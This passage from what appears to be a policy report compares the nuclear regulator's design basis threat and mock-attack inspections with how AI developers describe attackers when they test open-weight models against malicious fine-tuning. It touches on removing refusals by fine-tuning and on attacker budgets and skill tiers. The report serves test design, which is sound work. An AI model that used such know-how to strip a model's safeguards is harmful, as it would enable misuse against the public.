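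Each of these steps is reasonable, but together they allow very different estimates of the number of attackers. The attacks of 11 September involved nineteen hijackers in four teams of four or five, so the number could be five if you count the largest team or nineteen if you count the whole operation. We can't tell from the records which count is right for a power plant, because nobody has attacked one in that way. The NRC's own number is secret and may be neither of these. Intelligence and police officials told GAO that they had nothing to contradict the NRC's reading, but they also said that there was little intelligence about threats to nuclear plants, so their lack of objections is weak support.

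The analysts had more evidence about the size of vehicle bombs. They considered a range of sizes and based their recommendation on past attacks. The largest vehicle bomb used in the United States, which destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, was equivalent to 4,800 pounds of TNT. One of the largest used anywhere struck American military housing in Saudi Arabia in 1996. Officials at both the NRC and the Department of Energy told GAO that most vehicle bombs in terrorist attacks had been smaller than the one the NRC adopted.

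The size of the bomb determines how far away a plant must stop vehicles. As a rough engineering rule, the distance at which an explosion produces a given pressure grows with the cube root of the charge. Doubling the explosive therefore means putting the barrier about a quarter farther away, and some plants don't own enough land for that. One commissioner wanted a larger bomb in the DBT and suggested exempting sites that lacked the space.

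The analysts based the size of the boat bomb partly on its target. They recommended a charge large enough to seriously damage the structure that takes in the plant's cooling water, and reasoned that a bigger one would add little. This method is useful when evidence about attackers is thin, because the limit depends on what the target can withstand. The analysts based the weight each attacker could carry on the experience of NRC staff and contractors with security backgrounds. The commissioners then lowered that figure, and three of them indicated that it needed more study.

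A screening process based on past attacks tends to miss methods nobody has used yet. The NRC added vehicle bombs to the DBT only after two events in 1993, the bombing of the World Trade Center and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear site. The analysts also recommended leaving out infiltration by air because terrorists had seldom used it against fixed sites.

For malicious fine-tuning, some of the same questions would be easier to answer than others. Testers can find out fairly easily what is available, because many datasets, training programs and chip rental prices are public. It is much harder to learn how often attackers use them, because someone who fine-tunes a model on a private machine may leave no record others can see.

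### Stricter standards for worse consequences

The Department of Energy (DOE), which runs the American nuclear weapons complex, has its own DBTs. Its graded approach requires more protection at sites where an attack could do more harm. The strictest DBT is for sites that store nuclear weapons or the material to make them. DOE officials told GAO that the theft or detonation of a weapon would be "orders of magnitude" worse than sabotage at a power plant.

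The NRC also takes a graded approach, and argues that a successful theft takes a more capable group than sabotage does. Thieves have to get into a site and out again with the material, whereas saboteurs who are willing to die only have to get in. It therefore makes sense to specify a more capable adversary for theft.

Grading doesn't explain every difference between the two agencies. DOE has a separate DBT for sabotage at sites comparable to power plants. DOE set the number of attackers using intelligence similar to the NRC's, but it included several weapons that the NRC left out. GAO notes that those weapons would have forced power plants to add substantial security. The evidence and the possible harm were much the same, so the difference seems to come largely from what each agency thought it reasonable to ask of the defenders.

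A DBT therefore combines an estimate of what attackers can do with a decision about how much protection to require. GAO did not object to the commissioners making that decision, but it wanted them to state their criteria and keep the analysts' estimate separate. In 2003 the analysts had collected the nuclear industry's comments while still assessing the threat.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which advises governments on nuclear security, recommends a similar separation. Its guidance, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021), begins with an assessment of which adversaries exist and what they can do. Officials then select the adversaries with the motive and ability to attack the kind of site being protected, and combine their characteristics into a representative set. They adjust this set for policy reasons, such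 as cost and how much risk the state will accept. For sites where an attack would do less harm, a government can use a simpler document called a representative threat statement.

A developer of open-weight models could do the equivalent by publishing an estimate of what various attackers could do, then explaining separately which of them it had decided to test against. OpenAI's single paragraph combines the two, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI limited its attacker to a seven-figure budget because richer attackers are unlikely or because it thought planning for them was unreasonable.

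### How a mock attack works

The NRC tests sites against the DBT with force-on-force exercises, in which a trained team stages an attack and the plant's own guards try to stop it. The attackers have to reach a target set. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, defines a target set as the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core or expose spent fuel. In a simplified example, either of two pumps can keep a reactor cool. The two pumps together form a target set, so attackers who destroy only one have lost.

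When GAO observed the programme in 2005, an inspection took about 350 hours on site and typically included three mock attacks over three days. The attackers could use only the numbers, weapons, explosives and tactics in the DBT. Both sides carried laser equipment that simulated gunfire, and observers called controllers followed each participant.

An exercise ended as soon as the guards stopped the attack, so if they stopped it near the outer fence, the NRC learned nothing about the defences inside. Officials at the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, told GAO they would prefer the attackers to continue and challenge each layer of defence. NRC officials thought the idea was worth considering but had not worked out how to do it.

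At one site, GAO saw a defence that looked impressive but performed badly. Some or all of the attackers entered the protected area in all three exercises. In two of them, attackers reached their targets, although it was unclear whether the guards had already "killed" them on the way. In those two exercises, guards had left their outer posts once they had accounted for the maximum number of attackers in the DBT. This left the gap that the attackers had made in the perimeter unguarded, so a real group with one more member could have got in through it.

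The guards had learned the specification and were defending against it rather than against a real attack. A laboratory could make the same mistake by training a model to resist one fine-tuning recipe and then testing it with that recipe.

After the exercise, NRC inspectors stayed until the owner had installed extra equipment. The owner told GAO it spent another $37 million over the next six months. It raised guard posts, demolished buildings that could hide attackers and placed more guards near the vital equipment. At a repeat inspection, the NRC concluded that the site had defended itself adequately.

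At the time, the NRC had also just approved a voluntary test against attackers stronger than the DBT, open to sites that had clearly stopped the first two mock attacks. Such a test can show whether a site has a margin of safety or is only just good enough. But only the stronger sites qualify, and those that volunteer are likely to be confident of the result, so the results are weak evidence about the margin at other sites. A fine-tuning test could include the same step more easily. After finishing the specified attack, a laboratory could double the budget or add better data and see how much the score rose.

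### Secrecy and independence

A mock attack is a fair test only if the guards don't know what is coming, but sites got 8 to 12 weeks' notice of the inspection dates. In the exercises GAO watched, the attack usually began soon after the agreed period started, and the NRC followed the same schedule of day and night attacks each time.

GAO also saw information leak. During one of the safety walk-throughs held before each exercise, an employee made gestures that might have shown the guards which targets the attackers would go for that evening. At another inspection, guards could see attackers taking up positions inside the protected area before the exercise began. Many people knew the plan, though they had signed forms promising not to reveal it. GAO couldn't show that the guards had used any of this information, but doing so could have made them look better than they were.

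Others objected to the choice of attackers. In 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute hired Wackenhut to supply the mock attack force. Wackenhut was a security company that also provided services at about half of the country's nuclear power sites, so its attackers would often be testing their own colleagues. Critics saw a conflict of interest, since the company could lose business if its guards were defeated. The NRC answered that its own staff planned the exercises and judged the results. This dealt with part of the problem, but even a demanding scenario depends on attackers who are trying to win.

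In 2005 Congress made the exercises a legal requirement. *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) explains that the NRC must hold them at each site at least once every three years and simulate the DBT "to the maximum extent practicable". The agency must also reduce any conflict of interest that could influence the results, although the law lets it decide what is necessary. By 2026 the NRC itself was providing the mock attackers and the laser equipment.

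OpenAI's test raises the same question about motive, because the staff who played the attacker worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

### Results and the changes of 2026

The published results are much better than they were in the 1990s. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) describes an earlier programme that had tested 57 of the 68 plants by 1998. At 27 of them (47%), the guards failed to stop the attackers from simulating enough damage to cause a meltdown, even though the owners had strengthened security before the test. Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, has long criticised the NRC as too lenient.

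In 2025, by contrast, the NRC rated 30 of 33 exercises (91%) effective, one marginal and two ineffective. Three more were cancelled.

These figures can't be compared directly because the older one counts plants and the newer one counts exercises, including some at a uranium factory. The DBT also changed in between. Better defences probably account for some of the improvement, since plants spent heavily on barriers and guards after 2001, but easier tests or different counting methods could also account for some.

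The formal consequences of failing are mild. According to King, the NRC's executive director for operations, an ineffective exercise leads to a "Green" finding, the category for problems of very low significance. The owner must then correct the weakness.

In April 2026 the commissioners approved a major change to the programme, following a May 2025 executive order in which President Donald Trump told the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens on the industry. Safford (2026), the commission's secretary, sets out the decision in *Staff Requirements*. Plants will have a larger part in planning the mock attacks, and the NRC will present the outcomes as lessons and weaknesses to correct. After the present three-year cycle ends in 2028, the NRC will stop running exercises and instead observe one that the plant runs itself. Safford tells staff to prepare to move away from mock attackers and laser equipment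 provided by the NRC.

The commissioners rejected a staff proposal for two NRC-run exercises per inspection and kept the number at one. King had asked for the second because a single exercise may end quickly, involve few of the guards or test only a narrow line of attack. King also told them of a plan to score the complexity of each scenario and cap the number of DBT characteristics the attackers can use in it. Industry representatives are developing the scoring method, which NRC staff will evaluate before adopting it. Depending on the cap, a site could pass without ever facing the full DBT.

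The NRC argues that the new approach will keep the goals of its security inspections while using about half the resources. In Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, says plant staff know their sites best and can make the scenarios more realistic. Groom also expects both sides to learn more once they stop worrying about who won. The NRC will still choose the target and, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026), will keep the power to review and approve scenarios.

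Lyman takes the opposite view. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence*, he calls the new exercise a "stage-managed event" and compares it to professional wrestling.

Groom is probably right that plant staff know where a site is weak, but they also have a reason to keep the attackers away from those places. The NRC's control over targets reduces this problem somewhat, but the attackers' route, timing and skill also affect how hard the test is. Dropping the labels has another disadvantage for outsiders, since the NRC may then have no pass rate to publish.

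The exercises may soon matter more, because the NRC has proposed replacing many detailed security rules with broader standards of performance. With fewer detailed rules to check, it would have to rely more on tests of performance to judge whether a site is secure, just as it hands the running of its main test to the plants. The proposal, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), was issued in June 2026 and is estimated to save the industry $557 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the existing rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) warned that owners could use the proposal to weaken their defences dramatically. The proposal appears to have still been pending in late October, when gHale's *Rule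 to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order.

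## How was the nuclear threat standard revised after 2001, and who contested it?

The NRC has revised the design basis threat for nuclear power plants three times. In 1994 it added vehicle bombs. In April 2003, in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, it raised the number of attackers, expanded the list of weapons and increased the size of the vehicle bomb, but kept the details secret. In March 2007 it put a general version of the 2003 changes into its public regulations. Each time, the industry argued that the government should defend against the stronger attackers. After 2001, campaign groups and several states argued that the NRC was requiring too little of plant owners.

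### The first standard and the vehicle bomb

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the NRC must make sure that nuclear plants give the public "adequate protection", but Congress never defined the term. According to the Ninth Circuit in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), a later challenge to the DBT, earlier courts interpreted the term to mean that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides how much protection is adequate, but may do so when it asks for more than that.

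The NRC adopted its first DBT in 1977, though no law required it to. That DBT covered individuals and groups with hand-held weapons and possibly inside information. After the vehicle intrusion and the World Trade Center bombing of 1993, the NRC added attackers who arrive in a four-wheel-drive vehicle or use one as a bomb, and it required plants to install vehicle barriers.

The industry objected that the 1967 rule on enemies of the United States excused it from defending against such attacks. The NRC replied that building a vehicle barrier was much more practical than defending against missiles. It also called the change a "matter of prudence" that went beyond adequate protection, so it could weigh the cost of the barriers against their benefits.

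### The draft that went to the industry

After 11 September the NRC issued emergency orders while its analysts reviewed what terrorists could do. In January 2003 its staff sent a draft of a new DBT to plant owners, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), other federal agencies and the governments of affected states. The staff asked the industry what a private guard force could reasonably defend against, how much defending against particular adversary characteristics would cost, and how long the work would take. The analysts were still studying the intelligence when the replies came in.

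GAO compared the January draft with the version that went to the commissioners in April and with their final decision. NEI had objected to three items in particular:

| Item | NEI's objection | What the staff did | What the commissioners did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle bomb | Such a large bomb was unlikely, the police would probably detect it, and some sites lacked the land to keep it far enough away | Cut it to the size NEI had proposed | Accepted the smaller size |
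| Certain weapons | One would make plants' bullet-resistant shielding obsolete; another would cost $1 million to $7 million per site to defend against, then up to $2 million a year | Removed several and kept others | Removed two more |
| Insider who joins in the violence | Equipment would cost $2 million to $8 million per site, and extra staff $5 million per site each year | Kept it | Kept it, but let plants make it less likely by screening their employees |

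The final vehicle bomb was still larger than the one in the old DBT, so the industry had obtained a smaller increase.

NEI's estimates were high compared with what the industry had already spent. NEI put the cost of all security improvements since 11 September at more than $1.2 billion, or about $18 million for each of the 65 sites. It estimated that extra staff to deal with a violent insider would cost $325 million a year across all the sites, which would exceed that total in less than four years. These figures came from the industry, which had a reason to make them high.

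The staff reduced the size of the vehicle bomb because terrorists had rarely used one as large as the bomb in the January draft, and because the staff thought including one that large would not be reasonable or practical. They dropped some weapons because attackers had rarely used them in armed assaults, and others because terrorists had seldom used them, even though those weapons were widely available and violent criminals in the United States did use them.

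### What the commissioners removed

The commissioners then removed two weapons that the staff had kept. GAO thought the staff had strong intelligence to support including them. One had never been used in the United States but had turned up in weapons caches there. The other was easy to obtain and appeared in captured terrorist training videos. NEI had objected to at least one of the two, a weapon the staff described as a staple of terrorist arsenals since the 1970s.

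The commissioners gave no reason in the document that summarised their decision, but some explained their votes separately. One considered the weapons typical of an enemy of the United States. Another agreed that terrorists were now more likely to use them, but wanted the staff to find out whether private guards could reasonably defend against them. A third voted to keep both weapons and told GAO that he supported one of them because plants could afford to defend against it. These commissioners were therefore applying different tests to the same weapons.

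They also asked the NRC's lawyers for a paper on how to recognise an enemy of the United States. The lawyers wrote an analysis, but not as a policy paper that the commissioners could approve, so "enemy of the United States" remained undefined.

The commissioners relied on a long-standing NRC assumption that screening employees makes an active insider less likely. For the assumption to apply, a plant's screening programme had to include background checks, drug and alcohol testing, psychological evaluations and a yearly review by a supervisor. Screening cost much less than what the industry estimated it would cost to guard against violent employees, but it protects a plant only if it works.

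The commissioners told the staff to keep reviewing the threat. They also said they expected a period of "regulatory stability", without major changes, so that sites could adjust. Owners had until April 2004 to submit new security plans and until the end of October 2004 to carry them out.

### GAO's criticisms and the NRC's answers

GAO found the NRC's process generally logical and well defined, but objected that the analysts had consulted the industry while still assessing the threat, which made it look as if the industry had influenced their reading of the intelligence. It also objected that the commissioners had no stated criteria for deciding what a private guard force could reasonably face. For its report, GAO interviewed officials from NEI and the Project on Government Oversight, an independent non-profit.

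On the first point, GAO noted that the staff had made changes the industry wanted even though the intelligence had not changed. It did not claim that industry pressure had caused the changes. The staff had rejected some of NEI's objections, and analysts can reasonably change their minds about old evidence when someone points out a weakness in it. But the staff also considered whether a large vehicle bomb was "practical" to include, which depends on the plants and not on what terrorists can do. Giving practicality as a reason mixed two questions that GAO wanted to keep separate.

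Luis Reyes, the NRC's executive director for operations, gave the agency's formal reply in NRC (2006). He explained that the agency normally finished its proposals before consulting anyone, but had done both at once in 2003 to improve security quickly after the attacks, and had since returned to its usual order. He rejected "any implication of arbitrariness" in the commissioners' decisions, argued that detailed criteria could restrict their judgement too much, and said that their voting record explained the decisions well enough.

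GAO had read the voting record and was not persuaded. The record showed why individual commissioners had voted as they did, but the commissioners had used different criteria and emphasised different factors. GAO also said it was asking only for general criteria or definitions, which would have left the commissioners plenty of room for judgement.

The NRC later changed how it consults the industry. According to GAO's follow-up, the threat analysts now give senior managers an initial assessment before taking any part in collecting outside comments, and another branch evaluates those comments first. This largely deals with the problem, although the analysts may still hear the industry's views later.

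GAO also marked its recommendation on criteria as implemented, which seems generous. It cited the NRC's 2007 rule, which added several adversary characteristics and clarified that the 1967 rule concerned attacks that typically only foreign militaries could carry out. But the NRC had again refused to set detailed criteria for what private guards can reasonably be expected to face, saying they would be "unduly restrictive".

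The Department of Energy was revising its own standards in the same period. It had a new list of terrorist capabilities by February 2004. A task force finished re-examining its DBT that September, and a new version followed in October. DOE's standard for sabotage included weapons that made it stricter than the NRC's. The NRC staff had considered some of these weapons but removed them while drafting. The difference may be partly because the federal government pays for security at DOE's sites, while the NRC imposes costs on private companies.

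### Twelve factors and a public rule

The NRC made the 2003 changes by sending orders to plant owners, without first inviting public comment. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a community group in California, sued, arguing that this was unlawful. The case became moot when the NRC agreed to use the formal process for making a regulation.

The Energy Policy Act, which became law in August 2005, required the NRC to begin that process and to consider twelve factors, but not to adopt them. The table summarises what the NRC did with each in its final rule, *Design Basis Threat* (2007).

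| Factor Congress listed | What the NRC did in 2007 |
|---|---|
| The events of 11 September 2001 | Added attackers who form several groups and enter at several points |
| Physical, cyber, biochemical and other threats | Added cyber attack; kept incapacitating agents |
| Large, coordinated teams | Specified several patterns of attack; kept the number of attackers secret |
| Help from several employees | Removed wording that suggested a single insider |
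| Suicide attacks | Added willingness "to kill or be killed" |
| Threats from water and air | Added boats and boat bombs; left out attack from the air |
| Large explosives and modern weapons | Removed the words "up to" before its description of the weapons |
| Sophisticated knowledge of the plant | Added enough knowledge to find the equipment that matters |
| Long-lasting fires | Treated fire as a result of an attack and dealt with it in separate orders |
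| Attacks on shipments of spent fuel | Issued a separate order and planned another rule |
| Emergency planning around the site | Dealt with it outside the DBT |
| Theft of nuclear material | Kept a separate DBT for theft and updated it |

The new rule changed little for operating plants. The NRC's *Proposed Rulemaking to Revise 10 CFR 73.1, Design Basis Threat (DBT) Requirements* (2005) records that all five commissioners approved the draft, and explains that owners would not need to revise their security plans because the 2003 orders already covered the new requirements. Cyber attack was the only characteristic the NRC added after public comment, and it had already ordered plants in 2002 and 2003 to address weaknesses in their computer systems. The rule mainly made the general standard public and extended it to future plants.

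The public could comment on the kinds of attack in the rule but not on secret details such as the number of attackers and the size of the bombs. The NRC gave drafts of the secret guidance to NEI, plant owners and the states of New Jersey and Illinois. When campaigners complained, the NRC replied that these recipients had the necessary clearance and needed the guidance to plan their defences. It also said it had accepted no private comments on the rule.

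That answer was incomplete. The NRC's *Final Rulemaking to Revise 10 CFR 73.1, Design Basis Threat (DBT) Requirements* (2007), which records the commissioners' votes, contains an earlier draft of the same passage, in which the NRC staff wrote that the agency had also shared the guidance to get "specific comments" on it. The final rule omits this statement. The industry could therefore comment on the details that determine how strong the attacker is, while the campaigners had to guess at them.

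The NRC can change the secret guidance without going through the formal process again, as long as the changes fit the general wording of the rule. Industry groups wanted the guidance to be part of the regulation, so that they would have a formal say in any changes. The NRC refused, partly because this might have forced it to publish the details, but it agreed to produce a documented evaluation for future changes.

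### How many attackers?

Several commenters on the rule wanted plants to prepare for at least nineteen attackers, the number of hijackers on 11 September. The NRC replied that government reports differed on how to count the attacks. One described four separate hijackings, while the FBI treated them as a single act by four teams. The NRC's analysts had studied group sizes in hundreds of terrorist attacks, including a few unusually large ones, along with assaults on protected sites and terrorist training manuals.

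Commissioner Edward McGaffigan answered the campaigners more bluntly when he voted for the rule. He described the hijackers as "pilots and thugs armed with box cutters" and said there was no evidence that they had paramilitary training. He argued that a competent force of nineteen would have to train together, making it easier for the police to detect. He noted that about 8,000 guards protected 64 sites, or roughly 25 guards per site on each shift, and argued that attackers would probably need several times as many people as the defenders to be confident of success.

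A count of guards is weak evidence of how many attackers a site could stop. At one site, GAO had watched mock attackers get into the protected area in all three exercises. McGaffigan's argument about detection is more persuasive, and the NRC's analysts had used it too. But it depends on intelligence agencies noticing a large group in time, and the commissioners had endorsed their staff's working assumption that an attack might come without specific warning.

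The NRC said that planning for the worst case would be impossible because there was "no theoretical limit" to the attacks somebody could imagine, so its staff considered tactics that potential attackers had used, discussed or trained for. Considering tactics that attackers have only discussed or trained for lets the NRC respond to some new methods before anyone uses them, but only if the intelligence agencies learn of them.

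### Where the owner's duty ends

The NRC described the DBT as the largest threat it could reasonably expect private guards to defend against. Industry groups argued that the DBT had already reached that limit and that anything stronger was a matter for national defence. Their case was reasonable. A company cannot legally buy the weapons needed to fight an army, and in 1968 a federal court accepted the view that enemy attack is a risk "shared by the nation as a whole". Owners also have to design barriers for a particular bomb size, so frequent changes to the DBT can waste money already spent.

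In its brief to the Ninth Circuit, Public Citizen argued that the DBT should not depend on what private guards can reasonably handle. The problem with the NRC's approach is that it defines the threat partly by the strength of the defenders. If guards have weaker weapons, the DBT can be lower, even though the terrorists are no weaker. The NRC accepted that the limit could also rise, since it could reasonably ask better-armed guards to defend against more. The 2005 Act had just given it the power to authorise more sophisticated weapons for them.

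Other critics said that if an attack was too strong for private guards, the federal government should take over defending the plants. The NRC replied that it had no authority to arrange this and did not think it wise, because federal guards and plant employees would answer to different managers during an emergency, which could make the reactor less safe. The NRC also expected private guards to keep resisting a stronger force, even if they became less effective.

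Both industry groups and campaigners wanted the NRC to state clearly where the owner's duty ended and the government's began. The NRC said a fixed boundary was "neither possible nor desirable" and it preferred to help plants and government agencies coordinate their plans. Coordination is useful in an attack, but without a boundary it is hard to tell whether anyone has prepared for a particular attacker too strong for the plant to stop.

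Some critics suspected that "reasonable" meant "affordable". The NRC agreed that the law did not allow it to consider cost when deciding what protection was adequate, and said it had not done so in the 2007 rule. But in 2003 it had asked the industry for cost estimates and given the commissioners a summary of them. In 2007 it also said that it might consider the relative costs of different ways of meeting the requirements when it wrote the secret guidance. Because that guidance also contains the specific weapons and numbers, outsiders can't check how much cost has influenced them.

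### Jaczko's partial dissent

Four of the five commissioners approved the 2007 rule in full. The fifth, Gregory Jaczko, approved most of it but wanted two changes. He wanted the DBT to state clearly that attackers might use more than one vehicle bomb, as press reports said attackers had done overseas. He also wanted it to allow for attackers arriving by air, as it already did for those arriving by land or water. Jaczko wanted the wording to be broad enough for the NRC to add either method to the secret guidance if the evidence changed, but he did not say that the NRC was ignoring intelligence about them.

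Jaczko also agreed that the NRC had no public criteria for choosing adversary characteristics, and he wrote that it had not adequately defined an enemy of the state. He thought the limit on what a plant must defend against should be the point where the government would have to encourage private companies to form paramilitary forces, and that money should play no part in setting it.

For attackers whom nuclear plants did not have to stop, Jaczko proposed teams of federal, state and local police who would train at the plants and could defend or recapture them. He modelled these on the search and rescue teams that the government sends to collapsed buildings. This would have made the division of responsibility clearer, because a known force would have been preparing for those attackers.

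The other commissioners did not adopt his two wording changes. The final rule refers to "a land vehicle bomb assault" and includes land and water vehicles but no aircraft.

### The dispute over aircraft

In July 2004 the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a campaign group, petitioned the NRC to raise the DBT to cover the terrorist capabilities seen on 11 September, with a margin of safety. The petition, PRM-73-12, also asked the NRC to make owners build "beamhenges", shields of steel beams and cables set some distance from a plant's important buildings. The group believed these would let a plant withstand an attack with a jumbo jet. The attorneys general of seven states wrote in support. About 820 of the 919 comments on the NRC's proposed rule called for these shields or similar barriers.

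The NRC granted the parts of the petition that its proposed rule already covered, and in 2007 it rejected the requests concerning aircraft. It explained that actively defending a plant against aircraft would take military weapons, such as missiles. Someone would have to identify a hostile aircraft and get permission to fire very quickly, and the wreckage could harm people nearby. The NRC therefore left stopping aircraft to the armed forces and aviation security agencies. Plant owners had to prepare to limit the damage, for example by keeping the reactor and spent fuel cool after a large fire or explosion.

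This explains why plants should not have to shoot down aircraft, but it doesn't apply to steel shields, which are not weapons. In 1994 the NRC distinguished between defending against missiles and building a barrier, and required the barrier. The NRC's case against the steel shields, known as beamhenges, therefore depends on its separate claim that measures to limit the damage were enough.

The evidence for that claim came from detailed engineering studies of a limited number of plants. The NRC concluded that an aircraft was unlikely both to damage the reactor core and to release enough radioactivity to affect public health, and that workers would have time to respond. McGaffigan wrote that most such attacks would cause only "a very expensive industrial accident". He thought the shields would add almost no protection, at "exorbitant cost". Other studies after 11 September had described a meltdown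 as the worst case, possible only if several things failed at once. This is compatible with the NRC's conclusion, which was that such an outcome was unlikely, not that it was impossible.

Jaczko agreed that the DBT should leave out aircraft crashes, because existing plants had measures to limit the damage. But he strongly believed that new plants should be designed to withstand them. In February 2009 the NRC announced a rule requiring applicants for new reactors to assess whether their designs could avoid or reduce the effects of a large airliner crash. The NRC still treated such a crash as outside the DBT.

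Public Citizen, Mothers for Peace and the state of New York challenged the 2007 rule in the Ninth Circuit, with California's support. They argued that the NRC had acted arbitrarily by leaving out air attacks, and that it should have studied the environmental effects of such an attack. The NRC answered that analysing these effects would be speculative and that a terrorist attack would not be an effect of the rule.

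The court rejected the challenge in July 2009, with one of the three judges dissenting in part. According to Courthouse News, the judges held that "adequate protection" does not mean "absolute protection" and that plants need not defend against every possible attack. In such cases, judges may not replace an agency's judgement with their own, and ask only whether the agency considered the right factors and gave a plausible explanation. The ruling therefore established that the NRC could leave out attacks from the air, but it did not determine whether plants were safe from them.

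### The standard in 2026

The public list of adversary characteristics is still essentially the one the NRC adopted in 2007. The secret guidance may have changed since then, and people outside the industry and government might not know.

The list doesn't mention drones. It includes land and water vehicles, and "hand-carried equipment", which might cover a small drone that an attacker brings to the site. The wording seems less likely to cover a drone launched from several miles away. Jaczko's proposal concerned aircraft carrying attackers, so it would not clearly have covered a remotely launched drone either.

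Cyber attack remains on the list. The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026), published in June with its proposed changes to the security rules, include a revised guide to cybersecurity programmes for power reactors.

According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes security regulation changes*, the proposal covers more than guards and barriers at power plants. It would also change the NRC's rules on drug and alcohol testing, employee fatigue, and spent fuel stores that are not next to an operating reactor. In 2003 the commissioners accepted screening that included drug testing as a way to make a violent insider less likely, so changing the testing rules could also affect protection against insiders.

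The disagreement over the proposal resembles the one in 2003. The NRC says it wants to concentrate on "credible risks" and reduce unnecessary burdens. The Union of Concerned Scientists says the "clear objective" is to save reactor owners money. If the NRC adopts its proposed performance standards, the choice of attacker will matter more, because the DBT will do more to determine how much security a plant needs.

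## What should a specification say about an attacker's money, skill and time?

The NRC tells nuclear plant owners exactly how many attackers and how large a bomb to defend against, and withholds both figures from the public. AI developers publish their descriptions of attackers, but hardly any include numbers.

For *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) collected descriptions of attackers from the safety frameworks of twelve developers. A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker in either of the two fields Zhang examined, which were cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

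Most of the others used labels. Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors", Microsoft to "a well-resourced and expert actor" and Meta to "a group with extensive resources". Zhang asks what "well-resourced" means and where low skill ends and medium skill begins. A tester given only the label could reasonably spend $50,000 or $50 million.

Some companies define an attacker's skill by education. Amazon defines a moderately skilled hacker as someone who understands offensive cyber operations at an undergraduate level, and Microsoft defines a weapons expert as someone with a doctorate in a related field. These definitions are useful because a tester can recruit people with those qualifications. But a degree in biology doesn't show whether someone can fine-tune a model.

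Magic, an AI coding company, came closest to a usable specification in 2024. It asked whether a talented computer science undergraduate with malicious intent, three months and $1 million of compute would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. Because Magic gave figures, readers can see that the combination is odd, since few undergraduates have $1 million to spend on computing. Magic didn't say whether the student works alone, can hire help or already has access to the target.

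Zhang's survey ends on 21 April 2026, so some of the wording it quotes may have changed since. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had moved from version 3.1, which Zhang quotes, to version 3.4 by 8 July. Zhang quotes the September 2025 text of Google DeepMind's framework, but Google DeepMind updated the page announcing it, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), four days before Zhang's cut-off. OpenAI (2026) published an additional governance framework in May but kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation. By August it was preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

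Most companies in the survey mainly sell access to closed models. Zhang points out that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have published little about the attackers they have in mind, although they have the least control over their models after release.

### Six attributes

Zhang proposes describing every attacker by the same six attributes, so that a missing answer shows up as a blank.

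| Attribute | Tiers, from weakest to strongest |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Prompts existing models; runs a model independently; builds software around it; changes its weights; makes breakthroughs |
| Prior domain knowledge | None; knows the concepts and can follow a protocol; can plan an approach; can do the work and fix problems alone; has complete mastery |
| Organisational capacity | One to four people doing everything; about 4–12 with an informal leader; 12–30 with defined roles; 30–100 under central command; 100 or more with lasting institutional knowledge |
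| Operational infrastructure | Public resources; restricted resources, such as a university laboratory; purpose-built facilities of their own; large permanent facilities |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000; $1,000–$50,000; $50,000–$1 million; $1 million–$10 million; over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under a day; a day to a week; a week to a month; one to six months; over six months |

Infrastructure covers what attackers already have, and financial capacity covers what they can still buy. The distinction matters because a graduate student with $500 and access to a microbiology laboratory can do things that someone with $50,000 but no laboratory access can't.

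Zhang based the financial tiers on what past attackers spent. Of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million making sarin, the nerve agent it released in 1995.

The evidence on time is weaker. A database of 1,360 American terrorism cases had usable dates for only 272. A quarter of those took up to 20 days to plan, and another quarter took more than 285. For cyberattacks, Zhang used the time intruders spend inside a network before somebody detects them, a median of 14 days in 2025. That figure depends on how alert the defenders are as well as how patient the attackers are. Zhang treats both sources as rough proxies, and neither measures how long an attacker would spend collecting data and training a model.

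Two of Zhang's examples show why the attributes should stay separate. One is a radicalised graduate researcher who works alone for months, with good knowledge of microbiology, a shared laboratory, under $1,000 and little experience of AI. The other is a criminal group of five with up to $1 million, decent AI skills and rented infrastructure, but little knowledge of its targets and only a week to work. A developer could call both "moderately capable", even though the researcher mostly needs help with planning and logistics and the criminals need information about their targets. A test suited to one would therefore be of little use for assessing the other.

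The scheme has some problems when applied to malicious fine-tuning. Zhang puts every method of changing a model's weights in the second-highest tier of technical sophistication, so removing refusals, which can take minutes, is in the same tier as a long reinforcement learning run that needs a specialist team. The scheme also has no separate row for training data or for the number of attempts an attacker makes.

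A specification should give a figure as well as a tier, because the tiers are wide. An attacker with $900,000 can buy eighteen times as much computing as one with $50,000, yet both are in the "moderate" financial tier.

### RAND's five levels and Concordia AI's four types

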